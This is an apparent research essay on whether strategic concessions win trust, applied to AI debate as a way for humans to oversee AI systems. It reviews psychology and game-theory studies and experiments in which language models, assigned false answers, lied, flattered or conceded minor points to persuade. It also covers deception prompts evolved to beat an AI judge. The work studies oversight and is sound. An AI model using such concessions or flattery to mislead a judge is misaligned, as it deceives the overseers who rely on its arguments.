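If an admission works by making the speaker credible, it should matter most to people who judge the argument by the speaker. *How Processing Resources Shape the Influence of Stealing Thunder on Mock-Juror Verdicts* (2006) reports an experiment comparing mock jurors who could think carefully about the case with others who could process it only superficially. Stealing thunder made guilty verdicts less likely only in the second group. These jurors seemed to take the speaker's credibility as a sign that the arguments were good.

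In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980), people read a message with either two or six arguments from a likable or unlikable speaker. Those who expected to discuss the topic later found six arguments more persuasive than two, whether or not they liked the speaker. Those who expected to discuss a different topic were swayed by the speaker's likability rather than the number of arguments.

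A judge in AI debate has every reason to concentrate, which should make strategic concessions less effective. But an attentive judge may still lack the knowledge to check what the debaters say, and AI debate is meant for judges in that position. A careful judge who can't tell whether the mast lights and the beacon shared a circuit may still have to decide which debater to believe. Neither experiment tested people who were attentive but uninformed.

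Trust may also make a judge less attentive. In Wood's experiment, readers remembered fewer of Jim's arguments when he went against his principles, and the less biased they thought he was, the fewer they remembered. Wood interpreted this to mean that they had found an easy reason to believe him and so paid less attention to what he said. If a concession has the same effect, the judge might not notice that the quote about the mast lights contains nothing about the beacon.

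That finding may not apply when the judge cares about the question. Wood's readers considered the topic moderately important at most. In an earlier experiment by Eagly and Chaiken, the topics mattered more to participants, who remembered the most arguments when the speaker defied expectations.

### Explaining why one is confessing

A speaker can increase the effect of an admission by explaining it. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments on this with 1,573 students in Canada and Spain. In the main one, 201 students read about Brian, a politician who campaigned against corruption but whose team had accepted money from a prohibited donor. They learned this from either an oversight committee or Brian. In some versions, Brian also explained why he was coming forward, saying that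 he didn't want to break the public's trust and that dishonesty was unjust. In others, he described the extensive investigation that had uncovered the donation.

Students rated Brian's trustworthiness at 3.8 out of 9 when the committee revealed the donation and 4.8 when he revealed it himself. The rating rose to 5.6 if he explained why he was confessing and 5.7 if he described the investigation. Every version said that he had returned the money, so that alone doesn't explain the higher ratings.

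Across all six experiments, each kind of explanation made the speaker seem more trustworthy and slightly more credible than a plain confession did, but no more expert. Giving both explanations was no better than giving one.

These explanations added nothing substantive about the offense. A debater could likewise say, "I mention the key because the judge should have the whole picture", without giving up any more evidence. An honest debater could say the same thing sincerely, and the judge couldn't tell the difference. But Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues measured only what students thought of Brian, so their results don't show how much such a sentence would affect a verdict.

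They also cite a 2018 finding by Krylova and colleagues that people who confess seem more credible if nobody was likely to find out otherwise. A consultant, who has no opponent, should therefore get more credit for an admission than a debater whose opponent was about to make the same point. But the admission may also weaken the consultant's message, since Thistlethwaite and Kamenetsky found that opposing facts can do this when the audience doesn't already know them.

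### Judges who know that the debaters had no choice of side

A judge who knows that the experimenters assigned the sides can learn nothing from the fact that a debater defends the storm explanation. But that assignment doesn't explain why the debater would admit that Marta had a key, so the judge may attribute the admission to honesty.

That inference fails once the judge remembers that the debater wants to win and that conceding the key might help. The judge can then explain the concession without assuming the debater is honest, and so has no reason to trust the debater more. Sponsorship theory predicts an even worse result for the debater, because the judge would assume the volunteered point is especially important.

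Admitting a weakness seems to help a speaker even when listeners know the speaker had to take a side. In the assault trial in the study by Williams and colleagues, damaging evidence hurt the defense less when the defense lawyer revealed it, even though jurors presumably know that a defense lawyer will argue for the client whether or not the client is guilty. A judge may react differently, however, if the opponent points out what the speaker is doing.

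People may fail to use this knowledge because of correspondence bias, the tendency to explain people's behavior by their character even when their situation leaves them little choice. Lumen Learning illustrates a closely related error with an experiment by Skitka and colleagues (2002), in which participants read about two students in a trivia game. The students drew straws to decide who would ask the questions, and the questioner could choose ones he already knew the answers to. The error is to think the questioner is more knowledgeable, when anyone in that role would have looked that way. A judge could make a similar mistake by thinking a debater is fair-minded when it is only doing what wins debates.

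Inoculation and the blemishing effect don't depend on the speaker's motives, so they could work on a judge who trusts neither debater. A judge who finds a refutation convincing can still use it when the opponent raises the objection, no matter who supplied it. Still, a debate judge always knows that a persuasive message is coming, and Stanchi notes that people who know this tend to think of arguments against the message.

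Of the reasons a concession makes a speaker more believable, apparent open-mindedness should lose the most force in AI debate. A debater that changed its mind would have to give up and lose, so it can't act on any openness it shows. A judge who keeps this in mind won't give either debater credit for seeming receptive, because even the honest one would have had to defend its answer if the evidence had pointed the other way.

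## What should a rational judge infer from a concession?

A judge who hears a concession learns a fact about the case and that the speaker chose to mention it. The fact is evidence about the question, and the choice may be evidence about the speaker's honesty, because honest and dishonest speakers may concede at different rates. With one speaker and one judge, the judge can use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, to calculate exactly how much weight to give each.

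### Weighing the fact and the choice

Suppose the debater defending the storm says that Marta had a key to the beacon room. The judge wants to know how likely it is that the storm put out the beacon. When experimenters assign the sides, this is the same as asking how likely it is that this debater is the honest one. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule becomes:

odds after the concession = odds before × likelihood ratio of the fact × likelihood ratio of the choice

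The odds before are whatever the judge believed until then. Here they are even, or 1 to 1.

The likelihood ratio of the fact compares how probable it is that Marta had a key under each answer. If she switched off the beacon, she must have had one, so the probability is 1. If the storm did it, she might still have had one because she was the engineer, with a probability of, say, 0.8. The ratio of storm to Marta is 0.8 ÷ 1 = 0.8, so the key favors Marta's guilt by 1.25 to 1.

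The likelihood ratio for the choice to concede is how often honest speakers concede a point like this when it is true, divided by how often dishonest speakers do. If honest speakers concede 60 percent of the time and dishonest speakers 30 percent, the ratio is 2, which is evidence that the speaker is honest.

The odds become 1 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to 1, a probability of about 62 percent. The debater has gained 12 percentage points by admitting something that counts against it. With these rates the judge has made no mistake, because about 62 percent of the speakers who make this concession have the right answer.

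The concession rates must come from cases where the point is true. Speakers with the wrong answer have more true points against them, and so more to concede, and a judge who used overall rates would count that difference twice. A judge who already knew about the key should also leave out the 0.8, since the earlier odds include it. The concession would then raise the probability of the storm to 67 percent.

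If a concession raises the judge's confidence, silence must lower it. An honest speaker in this example says nothing about a key 52 percent of the time: 20 percent because Marta had no key, and 32 percent because she had one but the speaker chose not to mention it. A dishonest speaker says nothing about a key 70 percent of the time. If nobody else mentions a key, the judge should put the probability of the storm at 43 percent. Rewarding concessions therefore penalizes honest speakers who have nothing to concede.

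In the mathematical model in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019), debaters take turns revealing true facts, and the judge updates correctly on each fact but infers nothing from a debater's decision to reveal it. The paper leaves out lies because an opponent could point out a lie, and the judge could then check it and penalize the liar. This judge would put the storm at 44 percent after hearing about the key, so conceding the key could only hurt the debater. The model can't represent a strategic concession, because that depends on the judge drawing a conclusion about the speaker.

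### When dishonest speakers learn to concede

The 62 percent figure depends on dishonest speakers conceding less often than honest ones. If dishonest speakers also start conceding 60 percent of the time, the choice to concede no longer distinguishes the two groups, and its likelihood ratio falls to 1. Only the conceded fact still counts as evidence, so the correct probability is 44 percent. A judge who still relies on the old rates will say 62 percent.

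| How often dishonest speakers concede | Correct probability that the speaker is right | Answer from a judge using the old rates |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 62% | 62% |
| 48% | 50% | 62% |
| 60% | 44% | 62% |
| 100% | 32% | 62% |

If honest speakers keep conceding 60 percent of the time, a judge who uses up-to-date concession rates would discourage dishonest speakers from conceding more than 48 percent of the time. Below that rate, dishonest speakers have a reason to concede more, because a concession leaves a speaker better off than silence does, while above it they do better by staying silent. At exactly 48 percent, the judge stays at even odds whether the speaker concedes or not.

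If the judge's rates are out of date, nothing keeps dishonest speakers at 48 percent. Conceding then earns them 62 percent every time, so training that rewards winning would push them to concede whenever they can.

Training rewards honest debaters for winning too, so it isn't obvious that they would concede more often. They might do so because they have enough other evidence to stay ahead after conceding. Suppose a debater's other evidence favors its answer by 10 to 1. It can grant a point that favors the other side by 4 to 1 and still be ahead, at 2.5 to 1. A debater whose other evidence favors its answer by only 2 to 1 would fall behind if it granted the same point. Both would stay ahead if they conceded the key, which favors the other side by only 1.25 to 1 and would leave them at 8 to 1 and 1.6 to 1. A concession can therefore be real evidence of honesty if it greatly weakens the debater's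 case, but it should count for little if it barely does.

But the judge can't distrust everyone who concedes only minor points. If the storm had put out the beacon, the cook would not have found the switch turned off, and an honest debater defending the storm might have had nothing to concede except the key and the quarrel. The dishonest debater gives the same speech that this honest debater would have given.

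### Why a biased expert reveals unfavorable arguments

The economics paper *Strategic argumentation* (Dziuda, 2011) proves that a biased speaker may volunteer unfavorable arguments even to a fully rational listener. An earlier working paper with the same title (Dziuda, 2006) mentions a real advertisement that admitted the software dBase IV cost more and handled errors worse than competing products.

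Dziuda's model has an expert and a decision maker who has to choose between two options. Each argument favors one option, and all are equally important. The expert knows every argument and can prove any of them, but can't invent one or prove that there are no others beyond those presented. The decision maker doesn't know how many arguments there are.

The decision maker wants to choose an option only if a large enough share of all the arguments favors it. The expert is either biased or honest, and the decision maker doesn't know which. A biased expert wants one particular option to win regardless of the arguments, while an honest expert, in this model, is one who reveals every argument.

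In equilibrium, where no one can gain by changing only their own strategy, a biased expert reveals all favorable arguments and some unfavorable ones, up to a limit. Within that limit, the decision maker considers only the number of favorable arguments.

If a report with no admissions were the most convincing kind, every biased expert would send one, and the decision maker would learn to distrust it. A report with one token admission would then come only from honest experts, so the decision maker would believe it almost completely. Biased experts would therefore start adding a token admission.

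The only stable result is that reports with few admissions or none are equally convincing. If more admissions always made a report more convincing, biased experts would admit as much as possible, and a report with no admissions could come only from an expert who had none to make. A rational judge would then believe that report completely, which contradicts the assumption that admissions help.

When an expert admits one more argument against their own option, the admission has two effects on a rational listener, and they cancel out. It means that there are more such arguments if the expert is honest, and that fewer of them remain hidden if the expert is biased.

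For example, suppose a question can have up to 100 arguments, every combination of arguments for and against is equally likely, and half of all experts are honest. An expert presents 40 arguments for the storm. By Dziuda's equations, the limit is then about 20 admissions, and the decision maker estimates that 66 percent of all the arguments favor the storm, whether the expert admits none, ten or 20.

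- A biased expert who has 40 arguments for the storm and 60 against gets the estimate of 66 percent, although the true share is 40 percent.
- An honest expert who has 40 for and 5 against also gets 66 percent, although the true share is 89 percent.
- An honest expert who has 40 for and 30 against gets the correct estimate of 57 percent, because no biased expert would admit so many.

Biased experts therefore hurt honest experts with strong cases by imitating them. A single biased expert gains nothing by admitting ten arguments instead of none, but if all biased experts stopped making admissions, their one-sided reports would reveal their bias.

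Dziuda also finds that biased experts admit less, and persuade more often, when they are rarer, so concessions are most common where listeners already have good reason to be suspicious. If nine out of ten experts in the example were honest, the limit would fall to about 11 admissions and the estimate would rise to 78 percent.

The exact cancellation holds only if every listener is fully rational. Dziuda notes that if a few decision makers took reports at face value, reports with admissions would persuade even the rational ones more often. This is probably because biased experts would then lose some support among the naive listeners when they made an admission. They would therefore make fewer admissions, and each admission would be a better sign of honesty.

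In this model, decision makers do better the more precisely they know how many arguments to expect. If they know the exact number, the expert can hide nothing. They may even do better with a less well-informed expert, because they can more easily guess how much that expert is holding back. By this standard, AI debate puts judges in a difficult position, since the debaters know far more than the judges do.

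The assumption that fits AI debate worst is that some experts reveal everything. An honest debater has the right answer, but it too learns to choose its admissions for their effect on the verdict. As fully candid experts become rarer in the example, the estimate falls towards 61 percent, the figure implied by the 40 favorable arguments alone. At that limit, the judge should give the speaker no credit for admissions.

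The assumption in Dziuda's model that all arguments are equally important also fails in the beacon story. It prevents Dziuda's biased expert from choosing a minor point to concede. The debater in the beacon story can choose one, and so gives up much less to appear just as candid.

### Being truthful about small matters

A speaker can also earn trust through a record of accurate statements. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studies how people build such a reputation and when they benefit from exploiting it.

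The players are an adviser and a decision maker who interact over repeated rounds, some more important than others. The adviser is either a friend, who wants what the decision maker wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Only the adviser knows which. In each round, the adviser has information that the decision maker needs, the decision maker acts on the advice, and both then see whether the advice was true.

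In equilibrium, a friendly adviser tells the truth. An enemy may also tell the truth while the stakes are low, because an early lie would end the relationship before the enemy could do real damage. When a decision is important enough, the enemy lies. The decision maker then knows the adviser is an enemy and stops listening.

The more often an enemy would have lied, the more a true statement should raise the decision maker's trust in the adviser. Suppose the decision maker initially thinks the adviser is equally likely to be a friend or an enemy, and enemies lie about small matters half the time. One true statement then raises the probability that the adviser is a friend to 67 percent. If enemies never lie about small matters, the probability stays at 50 percent.

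Statements about the key are close to the second case, because the honest debater could easily expose a false one. Any competent debater would therefore describe the key accurately, so an accurate statement gives the judge little reason to trust the debater more.

Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, model a decision maker who may be secretly biased and an adviser who decides how much to share. They show that if the possible conflict of interest is large, both do best when the stakes start small and grow. The larger the conflict, the smaller the first decisions should be and the faster the stakes should grow. In each round, a biased decision maker behaves well just often enough for trust to build at the right speed.

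Both parties gain from this arrangement because the early decisions have value in themselves. Someone who is eventually betrayed has still had several rounds of good decisions. In AI debate, the verdict is the only decision, so accurate statements about the key and the quarrel have no value to a judge who then chooses the wrong answer.

Sobel's model also assumes that the adviser remains a friend or an enemy from one round to the next. Experimenters in AI debate assign sides afresh for each question. If they assign them randomly, an AI system that has defended the right answer ten times in a row is no more likely to have the right answer in the eleventh debate. Within a single debate, the side stays the same, but the judge doesn't find out whether the important claims were true until after the verdict, if ever.

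### Comparing one issue with another

*Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) shows that a speaker with an obvious bias can be credible without a reputation or any proof. The speaker has to compare two issues, so that any gain on one comes with a loss on the other.

The players are an expert and one or more decision makers. The expert knows the truth about several issues and can say anything about them without penalty, and nobody can check the statements. Everyone knows what the expert wants, which doesn't depend on the truth. The decision makers want accurate estimates, because they will act on them.

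One of their examples is a news network that knows how serious two political scandals are. The network would like its audience to think both are very serious, but it gains four times as much from the first. Each scandal's seriousness is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, so the audience starts with an estimate of 0.5 for both. Nobody would believe the network if it said that both were terrible, since it would say so in any case. It can, however, credibly play up one at the expense of the other:

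| What the network does | Estimate for the first scandal | Estimate for the second scandal | Value to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| Plays up the first scandal | 0.56 | 0.26 | 2.5 |
| Plays up the second scandal | 0.44 | 0.74 | 2.5 |

The last column adds the second estimate to four times the first. The audience knows the network's preference, so it reacts only slightly when the network plays up the first scandal and strongly when the network plays up the second. Both messages are then worth the same to the network, so it has no reason to choose the false one. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that a credible comparison of this kind always exists when there are at least two issues.

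The network in this example informs its audience but is no better off than if it had stayed silent. A speaker benefits from a comparison when a very favorable estimate on one issue helps more than average estimates on both. Chakraborty and Harbaugh illustrate this with a defense lawyer addressing a jury that must be unanimous to convict. Some jurors care whether the defendant is technically guilty, and others whether he deserves punishment. The lawyer can admit the client is a scoundrel while insisting he is innocent, or concede some guilt while stressing his good character.

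Either admission makes some jurors more likely to convict and others less likely, and the lawyer needs only one vote against conviction. In a simple version where opinions are evenly spread, the chance of conviction falls from 25 percent to 22 percent.

A debater facing a single judge cannot divide the audience this way. If the judge adds up the evidence on motive and opportunity, the debater is in the same position as the network. The debater could credibly say that the case against Marta is stronger on opportunity than on motive, but this would not improve its chance of winning.

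The assumption about the speaker's motives suits AI debate well, since each debater wants to win whatever the truth is and the judge knows it. But the listener must also know in advance which issues exist and how they affect the decision, and the beacon judge has never heard of the switch. A debater can fairly compare the key and the quarrel but leave out the switch, and the judge will have no way to adjust for the omission.

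### Treating silence as an admission

A judge who knew which facts to ask about could be much tougher. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines when a decision maker can get the full truth from people who have a stake in the outcome. In its model, one or more interested parties know the facts and can prove them. They can withhold a fact but can't misstate it. Each party wants the decision to go its own way, and the decision maker wants the one that best fits the facts.

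To see the result for a single party, suppose a seller's product has a safety score from 1 to 10, and the seller can show the buyer an official certificate of the score or keep it hidden. A seller with a 10 will show it. The buyer can then infer that any hidden score is 9 or less, which gives a seller with a 9 a reason to show it too. The same reasoning applies to an 8 and so on down, until only a seller with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing the certificate. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes any hidden score is a 1 and so learns every score.

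Such a listener doesn't trust a speaker more for admitting something. A seller reveals a score of 4 because the buyer would otherwise assume a 1. In the beacon debate, a judge who knew there was a switch could ask whether the cook had found it on or off, and treat a refusal to answer as an admission that it was off. The debater couldn't distract this judge by conceding the key.

This only works for a judge who knows what to ask. Milgrom and Roberts find that a strategically sophisticated decision maker who is well informed about the relevant facts and the parties' preferences may not need the parties to compete. A judge in AI debate may well be sophisticated and knows the debaters' preferences, but isn't well informed about the facts.

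An opponent can ask the question the judge missed. According to Milgrom and Roberts, a decision maker may need less knowledge and sophistication when the competing parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica say in summary that the condition for full revelation is that there is always a party who wants the truth known. An honest debater meets that condition if it can find and prove the decisive fact.

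Debate also needs enough turns. In Kovařík and Carey's model, debate is certain to reach the truth if the answer depends on no more facts than each debater has turns to reveal, because the honest debater can then reveal them all. With fewer turns, some relevant facts may never come out.

Length limits also make it risky for the judge to assume the worst about every omission. Under the 150-word limit that Khan and colleagues set, an honest debater would have had to leave out harmless details. A judge who treated each omission as an admission would hold those omissions against the debater.

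## Do AI debaters concede points when they are wrong, and does it help them win?

AI systems arguing for a wrong answer seem to make more conciliatory remarks than those arguing for a right one, but there is no good evidence yet that these remarks help them win. The most relevant data come from Jones and colleagues, who studied advisers talking to one person at a time and counted acknowledgements and capitulations, but not concessions.

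### Advisers with assigned answers

Participants in the four experiments first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. One question was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward. The questions were hard enough that people got only about half of them right.

Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser argued for whichever answer the experimenters had assigned, true or false. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model made by OpenAI. In the fourth, it was either the newer GPT-5 or another participant. In the first experiment, the experimenters instructed the model to persuade the person and build rapport, and allowed it to lie. Participants knew only that the adviser might not always be correct.

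Two of the researchers labelled 140 conversations by hand to compare how the advisers argued, and another language model, GPT-5.5, then labelled all 3,563. The two researchers' agreement scored 0.63 for acknowledgement and 0.48 for capitulation, where 1 is perfect. The capitulation score understates their agreement because capitulation is rare, and they gave the same label to 96 percent of the conversations. Agreement was 0.51 for both labels when GPT-5.5 was included as a third rater.

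The hand-labelled conversations all came from the third experiment. Nobody checked how reliable the labels are for GPT-5 or human advisers, who may phrase things differently.

### Acknowledgement and resistance

The language models acknowledged the other person's view in 57 percent of conversations, compared with 25 percent for human advisers. The models' rate may partly reflect the instruction to build rapport.

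Models arguing for a falsehood acknowledged the other view more often than models arguing for the truth, with an odds ratio of 1.68. For example, if models arguing for the truth acknowledged the other view in half of their conversations, this ratio would mean that models arguing for a falsehood did so in about 63 percent.

One possible reason is that an adviser arguing for a false answer has less to say. Models with the true answer used calculations and scientific principles more, and a model without a sound calculation may rely on courtesy instead. Another is that people push back harder when the adviser is wrong. Jones and colleagues accounted for whether the participant initially disagreed with the adviser, but two people who disagree may still differ in how strongly they object.

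Among participants who had started out disagreeing with a language model, acknowledgement was associated with lower odds of successful persuasion (odds ratio 0.39). If the models persuaded 70 percent of people without an acknowledgement, that ratio would correspond to about 48 percent with one.

It would be a mistake to conclude that acknowledging a view puts people off. Advisers mostly say "I see why you'd think that" to someone who has just objected, and people who object are harder to persuade. The following invented figures show how this could produce such a result even if acknowledgements had no effect at all. Suppose 100 participants are easily persuaded and 100 are resistant, and the adviser makes an acknowledgement to 30 of the first group and 80 of the second:

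| Participants | Persuaded, with acknowledgement | Persuaded, without acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|
| Easily persuaded | 27 of 30 (90%) | 63 of 70 (90%) |
| Resistant | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| All | 67 of 110 (61%) | 73 of 90 (81%) |

The acknowledgement makes no difference within each group, but the odds ratio for all groups combined is 0.36, close to the one Jones and colleagues found.

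To check for this kind of problem, they put the labels into a single regression that also controlled for whether the participant had disagreed or asked probing questions. Acknowledgement then no longer significantly predicted success or failure. This fits the resistance explanation, but it doesn't prove that acknowledgements have no effect. For example, if an acknowledgement makes people object less, a regression that holds their objections constant will hide part of the benefit.

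Jones and colleagues also analyzed each adviser's first message on its own, accounting for what the participant had said before it. Only flattery, such as praise for the participant's logic, predicted success, with an odds ratio of 2.49. Flattering someone does not involve conceding any point about the question. As on ChangeMyView, the kind words were directed at the person the speaker wanted to persuade.

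Misleading statements may resemble strategic concessions more closely, since the label includes true facts that have little to do with the answer. They predicted success both alone and in the combined regression (odds ratio 1.58), but human raters agreed least on this label. Advisers also rarely made misleading statements without false ones, doing so in only 51 of the 3,563 conversations.

These advisers had no opponent to expose a lie. Models with a false answer made false statements in 94 percent of their conversations. A debater facing an opponent and a quotation checker has much more reason to stick to true statements, so it may have more use for a harmless-looking concession. The study can't show whether debaters would respond this way.

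### Giving up the answer

Language models capitulated, meaning they gave up their assigned answer, in 8.0 percent of the conversations in which it was false and in just one of the 1,467 in which it was true. Jones and colleagues call this concession. Among participants who had initially disagreed, the models succeeded 71 percent of the time when they kept their answer and 8 percent when they gave it up.

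Some falsehoods were much harder to defend than others. In one puzzle, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and the question is when the jar was half full. The correct answer is day 9. Models that had to argue for day 5 gave up 54 percent of the time, and this puzzle accounted for almost half of all their capitulations. On 11 of the 30 questions, the models never gave up.

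Models defending a falsehood also gave up more often when they met resistance. They did so in 11.0 percent of conversations with someone who had initially disagreed, compared with 2.6 percent with someone who had agreed. But about a fifth of the capitulations came in the model's first message, before the person could argue back. In 14 conversations, the model corrected someone who already accepted its false answer.

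The designers of AI debates have worked to prevent debaters from conceding. Khan and colleagues had to revise their prompts carefully because models often abandoned a wrong answer even when explicitly told not to. The researchers attributed this to the models' training on human ratings. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* forbids its AI debaters to concede their answer, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) forbids its AI debaters to concede or abandon their assigned statement.

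Such instructions still allow a debater to concede a lesser point. Under the rules in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, debaters may even revise their claims and sub-claims during the debate. But a model may interpret a ban on conceding more broadly than intended and concede nothing. If debaters rarely concede under these prompts, that may reflect the prompts more than which speeches win.

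When a debater gives up, it helps the judge, because it is a strong sign that the debater's answer is wrong. This sign may be disappearing as models get better at following instructions. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations. This was partly because the researchers had dropped the questions that caused the most trouble, but on the remaining questions GPT-4.5 had given up in 4.6 percent of the conversations where it defended a false answer.

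Capitulations also explain a little of the advantage advisers had when arguing for the truth. In the conversations best suited to measuring this advantage, language models persuaded 81 percent of people who disagreed with them when arguing for a true answer and 71 percent when arguing for a false one. Excluding the few capitulations raised the figure for false answers to 73 percent.

### When people learn to distrust an adviser

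The main purpose of the experiments was to find out whether people notice that an adviser keeps misleading them. Over the first four conversations, some participants had an adviser who always argued for the right answer and others had one who always argued for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often the participant then switched to the adviser's answer:

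| Experiment | Learned the correct answer after each conversation? | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third | No | 38% | 48% |

The figures for the third experiment cover only participants who held a conversation, since others received a one-line hint. They are lower because the fifth question was the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. The third experiment is the best test of feedback because the researchers randomly chose who received it.

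People trusted the bad adviser much less than the good one if they found out the correct answers. Without that feedback, they trusted both about equally, and the gap between 38 and 48 percent could easily be due to chance. They still resisted many individual falsehoods, but didn't conclude that the adviser was unreliable. In the earlier conversations of the third experiment, participants without feedback accepted 81 percent of the true answers they had disagreed with and 48 percent of the false ones.

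An AI debate judge who never learns the correct answers has no obvious way to discover that a certain kind of concession usually comes from the wrong side, and could keep using outdated concession rates indefinitely. Even feedback might help a judge less than it helped the participants here, because they only had to learn about one adviser who stayed helpful or unhelpful throughout, while a debate judge has to learn about a tactic that both honest and dishonest debaters use.

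Feedback also left people unsure why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, participants gave the adviser that was always wrong an average rating of 5.7 out of 7 for how likely it was to have made mistakes, and 5.9 for how likely it was that someone had told it to argue for a wrong answer. People who can't tell whether an adviser is mistaken or wrong on purpose may see its admission of error as an honest correction.

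Trust in the language models also started high. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83 percent of the participants who disagreed with it in their first conversation, so an admission could do little to increase trust in it. A debate judge has to choose between two such systems, so a small difference in how candid they seem could matter more.

### What debaters learn when training rewards winning

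Advisers in these experiments followed instructions and were not trained on the results. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did train debaters to win. They had Llama 3 8B, a small language model, argue against copies of itself about short stories that the judge could not read. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts.

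At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. The debate then continued separately from each one, and the judge's final confidence in the debater's answer became the speech's score. From the two scores, Arnesen and colleagues calculated how strongly the model should prefer the first speech:

preference for the first speech = 1 / (1 + e^(−7 × (first score − second score)))

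If one speech concedes a minor point and scores 0.62, and the other concedes nothing and scores 0.55, the formula gives a 62 percent preference for the speech with the concession. Training moves the model towards that preference. The formula doesn't account for whether the debater's answer is true, so it would reinforce a concession that misled the judge as readily as one that was informative.

Whether this training produces concessions depends on what the judge rewards, and this judge seems to have rewarded evidence. By the end of this stage of training, the debaters' speeches contained 96 percent more quoted words than before. Their win rate against other versions of the model rose from 31 to 67 percent, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points.

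By contrast, models trained as consultants, with no opponent, used 70 percent fewer quotes, although this figure varied a lot, and 98 percent of the quoted material in their second speeches repeated their first. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an opponent's well-supported speech makes empty assertions easier to notice. A concession that gives up little may not be as noticeable, since it can come with real quotes.

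Arnesen and colleagues analyzed quotation and repetition, not concessions, but an example debate they print gives a hint of the trained style. The debate is about why a family is travelling through space. One side says the family are missionaries, and the other says they want to make money. In their replies, both accuse the opponent of misinterpreting a quote. They dispute what the quotes mean, not whether they are in the story, and neither openly grants that the other has a point.

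Rebuttals also seemed to have little effect on the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77 percent of the time after a debate and 75 percent of the time after reading speeches from two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. Either the debaters refuted each other badly or the judge gained little from the rebuttals. In this setting, answering an objection wins few extra verdicts, so training gives debaters little reason to grant a point in order to answer it.

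Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, kept the model fixed and improved its instructions. They began with 35 short prompts, each describing a way to argue, grouped into seven families such as rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. They tested the prompts in debate tournaments before an AI judge. After each tournament, they discarded the weaker half of each family, and a language model wrote new prompts inspired by the remaining ones. They repeated this for 20 generations. In one family, used as a control, they kept the worst prompts instead of the best.

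None of the starting prompts includes an instruction to concede. The closest instruction is to use "common points" with the opponent to create a bond. New prompts had to stay in the same family as the prompts they were based on, so the search could easily have missed a strategy based on concessions, even if one would have won.

In one run that Reedi and colleagues describe, the rationality prompts led until the deception prompts overtook them in the last two generations. The evolved deception prompts they print tell the debater to present itself as the leading expert and to stress that other experts agree, which is close to the opposite of admitting a weakness.

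The same approach might fail with people. Jones and colleagues found that appeals to authority predicted failure when they tested that label alone (odds ratio 0.56). However, their models also appealed to authority more often when the person disagreed. Debaters trained against an AI judge will learn what persuades that judge, and the judge in Reedi and colleagues' experiments came from the same family of models as the debaters.

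A prompt also only partly predicts the speeches it produces. A debater told to act as an expert might concede a small point because experts sometimes do. Reedi and colleagues analyzed the length, reading level and similarity of the prompts, but checking for concessions would require labeling the speeches.

### Concessions in essays by language models

Debaters may also concede out of habit, without training to win. *Argument Collapse* compares 1,039 short opinion essays that people wrote for 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by five language models on the same questions. It also covers longer essays from the *Boston Review*. A language model labelled each paragraph's role, such as support, rebuttal or concession.

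The clearest figures on concessions describe what came next:

| Next paragraph after a concession | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the main argument (*New York Times*) | 47.1% | 40.6% |
| Proposes a course of action (*New York Times*) | 14.6% | 28.5% |
| Supports the main argument (*Boston Review*) | 40.8% | 22.8% |
| Proposes a course of action (*Boston Review*) | 9.3% | 11.7% |

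These percentages show that after conceding a point, models are less likely than people to give more support for their case and more likely, especially in the shorter essays, to go straight to a proposal. They don't show whether models concede more often than people do. An essay that never answers the point it concedes is a nonrefutational message, which is less persuasive on average than one that does answer it.

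On questions with two clear sides, models also took a strong stance less often than people did, in 63.4 percent of essays compared with 76.1 percent. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models conceded that basic hygiene prevents disease and then criticized the pursuit of total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers made a similar argument.

That answer grants a point and keeps its conclusion, but it doesn't look like a tactic. The models had no opponent and no judge to persuade, and they could choose their own position. They may write this way about controversial questions in general. In a debate, the same habit could lead both honest and dishonest debaters to concede points, at least until training or instructions changed it.

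Training on human preferences may encourage models to concede points. When *Argument Collapse* compared human and model essays that made the same main argument, two scoring systems trained on human preferences scored the models' essays higher in every debate. But the essays differed in many ways besides their concessions, so the concessions may not be the reason for the higher scores.

### The experiment that would settle it

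No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned AI debaters to make concessions. Without one, the findings of Jones and colleagues support only the fairly narrow conclusion that language models sound more accommodating when they defend a false answer, at least when they talk to one person without an opponent. Neither the link between acknowledgement and failure nor the favorable result from ChangeMyView is good evidence of whether concessions help or backfire, because in both cases the speaker chose when to be accommodating.

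The records of a training run like the one by Arnesen and colleagues could help show, with little extra work, whether conceding points helps a debater win. Each round of training added 7,512 pairs of speeches, and both speeches in a pair defended the same answer at the same point in the same debate. Researchers could pick out the pairs in which only one speech made a concession and count how often that speech scored higher. The listener's resistance could not distort this comparison, because both speeches respond to the same debate so far. But the speeches would still differ in other ways, such as their choice of quotes.

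A proper experiment would change only the concession. In the beacon story, each judge could read one of three versions of the debate:

- Nobody mentions that Marta had a key.
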